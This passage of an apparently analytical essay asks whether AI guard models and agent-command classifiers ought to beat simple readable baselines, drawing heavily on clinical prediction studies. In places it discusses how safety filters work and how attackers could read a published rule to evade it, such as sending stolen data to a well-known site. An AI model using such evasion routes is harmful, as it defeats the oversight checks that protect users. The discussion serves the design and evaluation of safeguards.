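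best accuracy among understandable classifiers ≤ best accuracy among all classifiers

Understandable models are a subset of all models, so requiring one can never raise the best attainable accuracy and may lower it. This limit concerns the best possible model, which no developer has. Developers search with limited data, and searching a larger set can lead them to a worse model. In Dawes's student data, for example, regression did worse than equal weights, although it could have chosen equal weights. Blackman and Veerapen accept that a particular understandable model may beat a particular black box. The limit also doesn't count against a baseline test as such, because the test excludes a complex classifier only if it fails to beat the baseline.

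### How far the medical argument reaches

Besides a high score, London wants to know how accurate a system is relative to the available alternatives, and he wants trials that compare it with the usual standard of care. A points rule is an available alternative, so his standard gives some reason to include one in the comparison. Error Statistics, a blog on the philosophy of statistics, supports well-designed trials and asks why researchers shouldn't also test an AI model against a non-AI one. Rudin's proposed ban applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well, so it would not require anyone to accept lower accuracy.

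The remaining disagreement is about what the classifier has to outperform. Someone who cares only about performance would compare it with whatever protects users now, which may be an older guard model, a human approver or nothing. Anthropic did this when it compared Claude Code's classifier with human testers, and the classifier was clearly an improvement. But a comparison with the status quo can't show whether the classifier was the best protection available for the resources it used, because a short written rule might have blocked just as many commands.

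Other replies question how much a successful test shows. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, credits London for looking beyond accuracy to patients' health but argues that the comparison with drugs fails. Researchers often assume that a drug's measured effect will carry over to other hospitals if the trial included the relevant groups of patients, though philosophers of science dispute how far this holds. A model's performance can drop in another hospital in the same city because the staff label data differently or use a different camera. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but it could not grade many of the images taken in a Thai hospital with poor lighting.

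Blackman and Veerapen respond that these failures come from the training data and the testing, which a developer can disclose without explaining any single output. They add that a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer. They are right that readability does not make a model robust. But Grote's point still weakens the case for judging a model by its test performance alone, because test results are reliable only to the extent that the tests match the conditions of use. For a safety classifier, those conditions include attackers who deliberately change their behaviour.

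Hatherley and colleagues argue that a more accurate system doesn't always benefit patients more. Doctors may ignore an accurate system they don't understand, particularly after seeing it make a mistake, and patients then gain nothing from its accuracy. A less accurate system that doctors use well could save more lives, so a blanket preference for accuracy might itself be a lethal prejudice. This reply is much weaker for a guard model that blocks requests automatically, since no person decides whether to act on its output.

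Blackman and Veerapen generally reject the demand for explanations, but they find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling. They repeatedly answer objections by pointing out that a human still makes the decision and can give reasons for it. No human does this when a classifier stops a request or approves an agent's command by itself. Medicine's tolerance of black boxes is therefore a better precedent for a tool that advises human reviewers than for an automatic filter.

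Safety testing also lacks the outcome data that make drug trials persuasive. A drug trial can count deaths, but an AI developer who counts blocked requests seldom learns whether an answer the classifier allowed helped anyone do harm. "Tested performance" therefore usually means agreement with human labels. In medicine, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* treats accurate prediction and benefit to patients as separate properties and warns that evidence for one cannot replace a test of the other.

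Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, reject the choice between testing and explanation. They argue that thorough evaluation should be the default, and that people can then discuss separately whether a given tool also needs to be explainable. Software that speeds up image processing may not need explanations, while a tool that predicts complications may, so that doctor and patient can discuss the risks. Trials are also slow and expensive, and by their account developers discard most models before any trial because explanations show them to be clinically implausible, although they give no figures. A baseline could screen safety classifiers in a similar way. If a developer learns in an afternoon that a word list matches a new guard model on the test set, it can fix the model or the test before paying for weeks of expert attacks.

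Some replies appeal to what people are owed. Holm describes a patient with breast cancer for whom an AI system recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can say that the system is usually right but not why it recommends this over the alternatives, so they can't properly decide together. Holm limits the argument to such shared decisions. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI helps allocate medical resources. A user who loses access to an account because of a classifier might have a similar claim to reasons. But a developer could meet that claim by providing an explanation and an appeal, without showing that its classifier beats a simple rule.

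### Why a tie may be good enough

Someone can accept every argument for building a baseline and still object to requiring that the classifier beat it before deployment. A head-to-head comparison treats the classifier and the rule as alternatives, but developers often run several layers of protection, and a second layer is useful if it catches what the existing one misses. In medicine, for example, Grote cites a study of an AI system that acted as a second reader of mammograms, and describes systems in this role as about as accurate as the clinician.

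In the following example the numbers are invented. A written rule and a learned classifier screen the same 10,000 requests, of which 700 are harmful. Each catches 420 harmful requests (60%) and wrongly flags 465 of the 9,300 harmless ones (5%). They agree on 280 of the harmful requests, so each also catches 140 that the other misses. Together they catch

420 + 420 − 280 = 560

which is 80% of the total. They agree on 93 of the false alarms, so together they raise 465 + 465 − 93 = 837.

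| What triggers a block | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule alone | 420 (60%) | 465 (5%) | 47% |
| The learned classifier alone | 420 (60%) | 465 (5%) | 47% |
| Either one | 560 (80%) | 837 (9%) | 40% |
| Both together | 280 (40%) | 93 (1%) | 75% |

The learned classifier and the baseline have equal recall and equal false positives, so requiring the classifier to beat the baseline would block it and lose 140 catches. The size of that loss depends on how much their misses overlap. Together they would catch only 60% of harmful requests if they missed exactly the same ones, and 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%, if their misses were independent. Two guard models trained on similar data may well make similar mistakes. A written rule and a guard model work so differently that one might expect less overlap, but only a test on the same cases can show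 whether there is.

Adding the learned classifier brings 372 more false alarms, or about 2.7 for each additional harmful request caught. Harmful requests are usually much rarer in real traffic. If only 100 requests in 100,000 are harmful and the rates stay the same, adding the learned classifier catches 20 more of them and wrongly blocks 3,996 more harmless ones, or about 200 false alarms per extra catch. At that rate, a developer might prefer to block only requests that both classifiers flag, or to use one classifier to select cases for the other.

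Lowering the threshold of the classifier already in place can also catch more harmful requests, and it is simpler than adding a second one. If the rule could reach 80% recall by flagging 9% of harmless requests, the second classifier would add nothing. A fair test of an added layer therefore compares the pair with each classifier alone at the same false positive rate. This comparison may be impossible with a points rule, because its threshold moves only in whole points. For example, lowering the threshold of the invented agent score from 3 to 2 would block every command that reads a password, and there is no setting in between.

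Two methods with the same average recall can also differ in coverage. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are in English, and a list of English phrases catches 80% of those and none of the rest. Its overall recall is 72%, the same as that of a multilingual classifier that catches 72% in every language. The two are not equally protective, since an attacker can get past the phrase list by switching to another language. Equally accurate methods can also differ in cost. A phrase list costs almost nothing to run, but someone has to extend it for each new language and slang term, and over several years that work may cost more than retraining a model.

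Supporters of a gate can accept most of these objections and apply the full requirement only when a classifier replaces a rule. A developer replacing a readable rule with a learned classifier would have to show that the classifier is better, while one adding a layer would only have to show that the combined system improves on the existing one at an acceptable number of false alarms. Results for each language and each kind of harm would show differences that the average hides. This version of the gate is much easier to defend, but many new products have no rule to replace, so the developer of a product's first classifier could describe almost anything as an addition.

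### Context, secrecy and delay

The most obvious objection specific to AI safety is that harm in language depends on meaning and context. A question about the lethal dose of a drug may come from a nurse, a novelist or someone in danger, and a threat reads the same when its victim quotes it in a complaint. For an agent's commands, the context includes what the user authorised. If no short rule can make these distinctions, every guard model will beat every short rule, and the requirement will only add paperwork. It might also do harm if a developer advertises beating a baseline that had no chance as evidence of safety.

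Supporters reply that developers only have to build and test the baseline, not deploy it, so its inability to use context harms no users. A crude baseline also takes little time to build, and developers cannot be sure in advance that it will lose, as the word-count model's success on the compliance benchmarks shows. If the guard model wins easily, the result is mildly reassuring, while a narrow win warns of a problem with the model or the test. This reply works well when the baseline is used as a check or a published comparison. It is weaker when the baseline is a strict gate, because a developer whose classifier loses may have to deploy a rule that nobody would want to rely on.

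The next objection is that a published rule tells attackers what to avoid. An attacker who read the invented score for agents would see that sending stolen data to a well-known file-sharing site avoids the 2 points for an unknown address. Guard models have weaknesses too, but attackers can't find them by reading a short list of rules.

A developer can avoid most of this risk by publishing the baseline's results and a general description of its method while showing the rule itself only to an auditor. Knowing that a rule caught 60% of harmful requests helps an attacker very little. But secrecy gives up part of the appeal of a transparent rule, because outsiders can't improve it or tell whether the developer made it weak on purpose. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a statistician's online notebook, observes that explicit public formulas for risk scores in criminal sentencing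 are more open to democratic control and to improvement over time, even if they are no fairer or more accurate than judges. The objection to publishing the rule is strongest when the developer also deploys it, since attackers then gain directly from reading it.

The objection closest to London's is that waiting for a better comparison also harms people. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests reach a system each week, its current classifier catches 60% of them and the proposed replacement catches 80%. Each week of waiting lets through 200 requests that the replacement would have stopped. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the replacement catches only 50%, and that nobody would discover this for 26 weeks without a baseline. Deploying it would then let through an extra 100 requests a week, or 2,600 in all. Given the 10% chance, that is an expected 260 extra requests from deploying without a baseline.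 In the other 90% of cases, waiting lets through an extra 200 a week, which is an expected 180 for each week of waiting. On these invented numbers, the comparison is worth making only if it takes less than about ten days.

The calculation may overstate the baseline's benefit, because a direct test against the current classifier might expose the same weakness. It also overstates the long-term burden, because the developer does most of the work for the first comparison. After that, the rule and the test cases already exist, and checking the next classifier may take hours. Supporters can also let a developer run the new classifier as an extra layer during the comparison, or allow urgent deployments on condition that the results follow by a fixed date.

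The effect of delaying a classifier also depends on whether the public already uses the model. If it does, delay leaves people exposed. If the developer is holding back a new model until its safeguards are ready, delaying the classifier also delays the model, which postpones the model's benefits but doesn't let any extra harmful requests through.

### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much a readable decision is worth when it is no more accurate. Much of it, however, depends on facts that researchers can investigate:

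1. How much accuracy do complex models add when researchers make a serious effort with both methods? If they usually add a lot, a gate would stop few good classifiers. If they add little, the gate would stop many, and it would matter more what else those classifiers offer.
2. Can people who read a short score find its mistakes? If they can't, there is less reason to prefer the score in a tie.
3. How close do word counts and written rules come to guard models on real requests and on agents' commands?
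4. Does a classifier's lead last on unfamiliar data and against attackers, and how much does reading a rule help an attacker who could also learn by trial and error?
5. When a rule and a learned classifier tie, how many different cases do they catch at the same false positive rate? The argument for layers depends on this number.
6. How long does a serious baseline take to build, and how often would it expose a weakness that ordinary testing misses?
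7. Would developers build a strong baseline if nothing depended on the result? Those who want publication alone need the answer to be yes. A gate gives developers a reason to do the comparison, but also a reason to make the baseline weak.

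## How much accuracy complex models add in clinical prediction

Many medical research teams have fitted a simple model and a complex one to the same patient data to see how much accuracy the complexity adds. The simple model is usually logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. With ten or twenty inputs, anyone with a calculator can reproduce the result, so it counts as a transparent baseline. The complex models are mostly neural networks, boosted trees and random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees.

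### Ties in the careful comparisons

Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, gathered studies published between January 2016 and August 2017 that used both logistic regression and machine learning to predict a yes-or-no outcome for individual patients. They kept 71 of the 927 articles they found. The medians were 1,250 patients per study, 19 candidate inputs, and only eight patients with the rarer outcome per input. Fifty-eight studies reported usable AUCs, which gave 282 comparisons between a logistic regression and a machine learning model.

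The reviewers checked every comparison for five faults:

1. The researchers tested accuracy in a biased or unclear way.
2. They used the data to pre-select inputs for one method but not the other.
3. They treated continuous measurements, such as age, differently for the two methods.
4. They gave the two methods different inputs.
5. They corrected for a rare outcome with only one of the methods.

The reviewers rated a comparison as at low risk of bias only if it clearly had none of these faults. They measured differences on the scale ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), which stretches out values near 1. The last column below converts each average into an ordinary AUC, assuming logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75.

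| Comparisons | Number | Average lead of machine learning (95% interval) | Its AUC if logistic regression has 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 |
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.79 |

On average, machine learning had no advantage in the careful comparisons and a considerable one in the rest. But the interval around that zero estimate is fairly wide. In the same example, machine learning's average AUC could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.78, so the review doesn't rule out a gain of 0.03.

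Neither method was at its best in these studies. The machine learning average includes single decision trees, which did worse than the other methods and which few developers would now choose. Most of the neural networks had just one hidden layer. The logistic regressions were basic too, as only seven of the 71 studies checked whether risk followed a curve instead of a straight line. Christodoulou and colleagues also left out models that work on images, signals or other data with huge numbers of measurements, where one would expect complexity to help most.

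Almost all of this evidence concerns how well models rank patients by risk. Fifty-six of the studies never discussed calibration, which is whether, for example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. Only one examined whether acting on the predictions would do more good than harm, which is what net benefit measures.

### How a weak test favours the complex model

In 48 of the 71 studies, the testing procedure was unclear or potentially biased for at least one method. Researchers commonly chose a model's settings or inputs using data from all the patients, including those they later tested it on. This helps flexible models more than rigid ones because flexible models have more settings to adjust.

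Suppose ten versions of a model all have a true AUC of 0.75, and a researcher tests each one on the same 200 patients, 36 of whom have the outcome, then reports the best score. With so few patients, chance typically moves a measured AUC by about 0.05. If the ten chance errors were independent, the best score would be about 0.83 on average. The actual boost would be smaller because all ten versions are tested on the same patients, but the researcher would still report an improvement that doesn't exist. A plain logistic regression has no settings to tune, so the researcher would test it only once, and its score wouldn't be inflated in this way.

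This mechanism could plausibly explain much of the gap between the two groups of comparisons, but the review did not test it. Studies with poor methods may also have differed in their patients or outcomes. Developers of guard models are likewise tempted to reword a prompt or move a threshold after looking at the test results.

### Later reviews

*Comparison of machine learning models with conventional statistical methods* (2025), a more recent meta-analysis, is less favourable to simple models than its conclusion suggests. It covers 59 studies that predicted patients' outcomes after doctors reopened a narrowed heart artery. For each outcome, the reviewers pooled the results of each study's best machine learning model and, separately, those of its best logistic regression or conventional risk score.

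| Outcome | Machine learning AUC | Logistic regression or risk score AUC | P-value | Studies at high risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, followed for a year or more | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 93% |
| Death within a year | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 70% |
| Bleeding | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 89% |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 69% |
| Major cardiac events | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 86% |

All five differences favour machine learning, by 0.04 to 0.10, but none was statistically significant, so the reviewers concluded that the two kinds of model were comparable. A non-significant result from a few studies is poor evidence of equality, and the figures for kidney injury and cardiac events come from only four studies each. The reviewers also compared the two pooled averages as though they came from unrelated patients, which made a real difference harder to detect.

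There are equally good reasons to distrust machine learning's leads over logistic regression. Most of the studies had the kinds of flaws that accompanied inflated results in Christodoulou and colleagues' review, and picking the best of several machine learning models per study inflates the leads further. Many studies also gave logistic regression fewer inputs. In predicting long-term deaths, the lead was 0.03 where the models had similar inputs and 0.06 where the inputs differed. For deaths within a year, though, similar inputs made no such difference.

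A machine learning model can fall behind a conventional score when both are tested on new patients. The reviewers cite a validation of PRAISE, a machine learning score for patients who have had a heart attack or similar emergency. PRAISE had an AUC of 0.75, while the conventional GRACE 2.0 risk score had 0.81.

Reviews in other specialties are also inconclusive. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (2026), on a complication of stomach cancer surgery, reports a pooled AUC of 0.846 for machine learning and 0.775 for regression. But the machine learning figure comes from only two studies, which had different patients from the four regression studies. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, *Early detection of sepsis using machine learning algorithms* (2024) covers 73 studies and rates the evidence that machine learning beats traditional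 scores as "low".

### Six warning scores on the same admissions

Many research models never reach a hospital, so comparisons between tools already on sale are more useful to someone deciding what to deploy. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 admissions to seven hospital sites in the north-eastern United States. The aim was to predict death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. These outcomes occurred in 16,693 admissions.

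Three of the tools were points scores: NEWS, its successor NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The other three were commercial AI products: eCART, which uses boosted trees, and the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index, which are proprietary. Many American hospitals use Epic's electronic record system, which makes its index the most widely available of the three.

To compare the tools fairly, Edelson and colleagues set each tool's threshold so that its recall was as close as possible to that of a NEWS total of 5. The precision column is based on individual readings, and the last two columns are based on admissions.

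| Score | AUC | Precision | Admissions with an alert | Deteriorating patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 73,761 | 13,989 |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 107,208 | 13,719 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 76,287 | 11,805 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 121,471 | 13,685 |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 131,572 | 13,792 |

eCART was clearly the best. It flagged almost as many deteriorating patients as NEWS while raising an alert on 36% fewer admissions. At a stricter threshold, matched to a NEWS total of 7, it flagged 1,473 more deteriorating patients than NEWS and still alerted on fewer admissions. The Epic index did worse than a score that nurses can add up on paper. At the stricter threshold its first alert came a median of one hour before the patient deteriorated, compared with eight hours for NEWS and 11 for eCART.

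A hospital that required each product to beat NEWS would have accepted eCART and had good reason to question the other two. The requirement would have been useful here without excluding a much better complex model. Edelson and colleagues recommend NEWS as a standard comparator because it is public, performs well and has established thresholds.

The ranking is open to dispute, partly because the authors include someone from AgileMD, the company behind eCART. Staff could also see the Epic and Rothman scores at the time and may have prevented some of the outcomes those scores predicted, whereas the researchers calculated eCART and the points scores afterwards from records. In two of three earlier studies at other hospitals, the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS. But one of those studies counted calls to an emergency team as deterioration, and staff may have made some of the calls because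 the Epic score was high.

It is also hard to tell how much of eCART's lead comes from its complexity. Its boosted trees can learn that two findings are more dangerous together than their separate effects suggest, but it also has dozens of extra inputs, including trends over time. Two of its most important inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the previous 24 hours. None of the other five scores uses these two inputs, though a points score could include them.

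Extra inputs can improve a simple score. *Predicting in-hospital mortality and unanticipated admissions to the intensive care unit* combined NEWS with a score for routine blood tests, using a formula that gives older tests less weight. In later patients at two English hospital groups, the AUC rose from 0.877 to 0.901 and from 0.898 to 0.916. Those gains are less than half of eCART's 0.066 lead over NEWS, though the studies are not directly comparable. A learned model can also barely improve on a simple score. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, an earlier version of eCART had an AUC of 0.775, compared with 0.766 for NEWS and 0.834 for the current version.

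### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model is the best-known clinical prediction tool that hospitals adopted before anyone outside the company had tested it properly. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the model, which scores each patient every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.63. At the threshold they examined, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a recall of 33%. It raised alerts on 6,971 stays (18%), with a precision of 12%. Doctors had given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the sepsis cases it flagged, so it added little to what staff were already doing.

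Most of the discrepancy came from different definitions of a correct prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after treatment began. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

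The original model in this episode was a form of logistic regression, although people often cite the episode as a failure of black-box AI. The model's form was simple, but it was not transparent because its weights were secret. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that it may have done badly partly because it used antibiotic orders as an input and learned from poor outcome labels. Restricting a model's form does not fix such problems, although publishing the inputs would have let doctors notice the antibiotic orders.

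The second version of Epic's sepsis model uses boosted trees. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned the new version on its own patients. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. We can't tell how much the trees contributed, because Epic dealt with earlier design problems at the same time and the local tuning may also have helped. False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases over the whole stay, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours.

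*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned second version on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston and scored it in two ways. Counting each stay once, by its highest relevant score, gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judging the scores hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours, gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method makes the model look better partly because patients without sepsis usually went home within hours and had little time to trigger a false alert. The choice of scoring method changed the AUC by 0.24, far more than the choice between simple and complex models does in most of these studies. A developer could similarly inflate a safety classifier's results by scoring whole conversations when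 the classifier will have to judge each message.

Few of these studies compared the sepsis model with a simple score. Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023), in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, compared a sepsis prediction model with three standard clinical scores on 60,507 admissions. The model separated patients with and without sepsis better than all three scores, but it took longer to turn positive than two of them. Because early treatment saves lives, neither the model nor the two faster scores are clearly preferable.

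Epic's other tools have mixed records too. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled outside tests of several in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The deterioration index averaged 0.79, in line with Epic's own figures. The first sepsis model averaged 0.65. A model meant to identify patients near the end of life averaged 0.76, compared with the 0.89 Epic had reported.

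### Images, waveforms and long records

Complex models are clearly more accurate than simple ones when the input is an image, a heart trace or free text. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that data quality generally matters more than the choice of model, but accepts that machine learning is better on images and text.

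Long series of measurements fall somewhere in between. *Interpretable Predictive Models for Healthcare via Rational Logistic Regression* (2024) introduces a more flexible version of logistic regression for data recorded over time. In predicting sudden deterioration in patients, it scored 52% higher than ordinary logistic regression on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that suits rare outcomes. With about a tenth of the training data, the gain fell to 31%. The 52% gain is one of the largest over a simple model in the clinical evidence, but the model was also designed to be interpretable, and it beat two deep-learning systems. The result fits Rudin's complaint that researchers often compare complex models with ones that are too simple.

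A very large number of patients does not by itself give complex models an advantage. HealthExec's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction* describes a comparison of 19 methods, 12 of them machine learning, for predicting the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from the records of 3.6 million people in the UK. The machine learning models were no more consistent than the statistical ones. Both kinds did worst when they assumed that patients whose records had stopped were still healthy.

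### The limit set by the inputs

Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026), in *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, offer a mathematical account of these ties. They measure performance by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of healthy people a model correctly clears. For each possible patient record x, let p₁(x) be the share of ill people who have that record and p₀(x) the share of healthy people who do. The best balanced accuracy any model can reach is

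½ (1 + κ), where κ = ½ × the sum over all x of |p₁(x) − p₀(x)|

Suppose the record contains only one yes-or-no finding, present in 70% of ill people and 20% of healthy ones. Then κ = ½ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and the ceiling is 0.75. The rule "flag anyone with the finding" already reaches it, because it catches 70% of ill people and clears 80% of healthy ones, which averages 75%. A neural network can do no better without another measurement.

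Chowdhury and colleagues estimated this ceiling for three sets of American health data. For diabetes, using 253,680 telephone interviews, the ceiling was 0.7522 and the best model reached 0.7518. For hospital readmission, using 99,343 hospital stays, the ceiling was 0.6225 and the best model reached 0.6223. In the third data set, on blood sugar, the ceiling was 0.711 with questionnaire answers alone, 0.715 with physical measurements alone, and 0.762 with both. By these estimates, a better model could have added almost nothing on the first two data sets, while combining two kinds of information raised the ceiling on the third.

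The near-perfect matches are weaker evidence than they look. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate the ceiling from a model's own predicted probabilities, and any well-calibrated model will appear close to a ceiling calculated this way, even if it has missed a pattern. They partly address this by checking whether the estimate keeps rising with more training data. It levelled off for the telephone interviews but was still rising slightly for readmission, so they treat the readmission figure as a lower bound.

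Language models have not clearly overcome these limits. Chowdhury and colleagues list language models, logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks among the methods whose AUCs on structured patient records frequently fall between about 0.78 and 0.88, while systems that use images or heart traces can exceed that range. Current language models are more capable than the ones in those studies, but no model can recover information that the record doesn't contain.

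The same mathematics limits how far the ties between simple and complex medical models apply to safety classifiers. Summarising an input can lower the best accuracy achievable from it but never raise it. Logistic regression and a random forest usually tie when both use the same table of findings. A points rule for an AI agent's commands uses only a few extracted findings, while a guard model uses the full text, so the guard model's best achievable accuracy may be higher.

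### When simple scores hold up

Simple models are most favoured when a few strong predictors are available, like the vital signs in NEWS. Hu and colleagues write that clinical data sets typically contain a small number of inputs, which doctors chose for good reason and which interact little. Even then, simplifying a model further may reduce its accuracy. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* compares a full regression with a simplified version. In an outside group of 440 patients, the full model had an AUC of 0.84 and the simplified one 0.80, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

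Small samples also tend to favour simple models. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which a random forest needed more than 20 times as many events per input as logistic regression to perform stably. Newer methods are weakening this advantage. In *PMLBmini* (2024), a benchmark of small data sets from many fields, logistic regression came within 3% of the best automated or deep-learning method on 55% of the data sets, but it ranked significantly below TabPFN. TabPFN is a neural network pre-trained on artificial tables to work with little data. For guard models, small samples matter mainly when a new kind of misuse has just appeared.

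Noisy outcomes narrow the gap, as the theory behind large sets of nearly optimal models predicts. *ClinicalBench* (2024) illustrates this well because it uses the same methods and the same database of hospital records to predict different outcomes. The AUCs below come from models trained on 40% of the original training set.

| Outcome | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
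| Death | 0.947 | 0.929 | 0.812 |
| Length of stay | 0.915 | 0.906 | 0.832 |
| Readmission | 0.642 | 0.661 | 0.536 |

Logistic regression did slightly better than XGBoost on readmission, which is hard to predict from a hospital record. For deaths, XGBoost's lead of 0.018 means that it was about 25% less likely than logistic regression to give a patient who died a lower risk than one who survived. The single tree is the easiest of the three models to follow but did much worse on every outcome, so a developer who used it as the only baseline would greatly overstate the value of XGBoost.

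The evidence on whether complex models transfer worse to new populations is mixed. PRAISE performed worse than an older score on new patients, which is consistent with that view. But across the seven sites in Edelson and colleagues' comparison, eCART's AUC ranged from 0.866 to 0.931, NEWS's from 0.784 to 0.870 and the Epic index's from 0.727 to 0.856, so the best complex model also varied the least. Epic's first sepsis model had a simple form, yet its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 between hospitals in the studies that Patel and colleagues pooled. The choice of inputs may matter more than the form of the model. A breathing rate of 25 means much the same in any hospital, whereas an order for antibiotics, one of the sepsis model's inputs, also reflects the habits of local doctors.

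## Whether people can check a simple score and find its errors

Much of the appeal of a transparent baseline comes from the belief that people who can read a rule will notice what is wrong with it. Medicine offers a fair test, because doctors have used readable formulas for decades and some of those formulas had serious faults. Someone auditing a readable score can do four things:

1. Read the terms, asking whether each one belongs in the rule and counts in the right direction.
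2. Recompute a case by hand, to check that whoever applied the rule added it up correctly.
3. Test calibration by group, checking that the predicted risks match what happens to, say, women as well as men.
4. Revise the points and repeat the test.

Reading a score's terms requires only the formula and some knowledge of the subject. Testing its calibration also requires many records of what happened to people. If 100 women received a predicted risk of 20%, the share who have the outcome could fall between about 12% and 28% by chance alone. With 2,500 women, the range narrows to roughly 18% to 22%. Calibration is therefore hard to check for small groups, even when the score is simple.

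### The asthma rule

In his case against preferring simple models, London discussed a neural network that rated asthmatics with pneumonia as low-risk. The network came from a large American project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the researchers found the problem. They had also trained a less accurate program that learned if-then rules, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

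People without medical training could see that this pattern was odd. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors thought it was probably real and came from the intensive care that asthmatics usually received.

Some invented numbers show how good treatment can reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die under ordinary care, compared with 10% of other patients, and intensive care cuts the asthmatics' death rate to 6%. The hospital's records then show 6% against 10%. Logistic regression works in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so if the patients are otherwise alike its weight for asthma will be

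ln(0.06 / 0.94) − ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −0.55

To decide whom to admit, the hospital needs the weight that would apply under ordinary care:

ln(0.20 / 0.80) − ln(0.10 / 0.90) = +0.81

If every asthmatic in the records went to intensive care, more records of the same kind would only make the wrong answer more precise.

A neural network trained on these records would learn the same pattern, but it has no single weight for asthma, because the effect depends on many weights and can vary with the patient's other findings. The team knew how to repair the network for asthma, for example by retraining it without asthmatics. They decided not to use it because they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns it had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home. The team used logistic regression instead, although on one data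 set its AUC was only 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the network. The regression also had a negative weight for asthma, but they could change it to zero or a positive number.

Anyone who already suspects that a black-box model mishandles asthma can check by copying some patients' records, changing asthma from "no" to "yes" and seeing whether the predicted risk falls. A readable model mainly helps people find faults they haven't thought to look for.

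Caruana and colleagues later applied a newer kind of additive model to 14,199 patients from the same project. The model has 56 terms, each of which can be drawn as a graph or heat map, and its AUC of 0.857 was slightly higher than a random forest's 0.846. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s team had readable models too, but had not recognised either of these patterns. The graph for heart rate also revealed a fault in the data, which had no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

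This is good evidence that experts can find errors by reading a model, but it comes from the people who developed the method. It also shows some limits. First, as London argued, a prediction can suit one purpose and not another. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) gives the example of a health insurer, who could use the pneumonia model without repairing it. Second, the records may not contain the correct value. Doctors can see that the asthma weight should not be negative, but they have to use their judgement to choose a replacement.

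Size is the third limit. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms. Their paper shows only the six most important terms for each of three patients. A word-count classifier with thousands of weights has the same problem. Reviewers can start with the terms that affect accuracy most, as Caruana and colleagues suggest, but a rare and dangerous term may be far down the list.

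### Race terms in two medical formulas

Doctors use a patient's level of creatinine, a waste product, together with age and sex to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. This estimate is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a lower number means worse kidney function. A widely used equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, as *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* reports.

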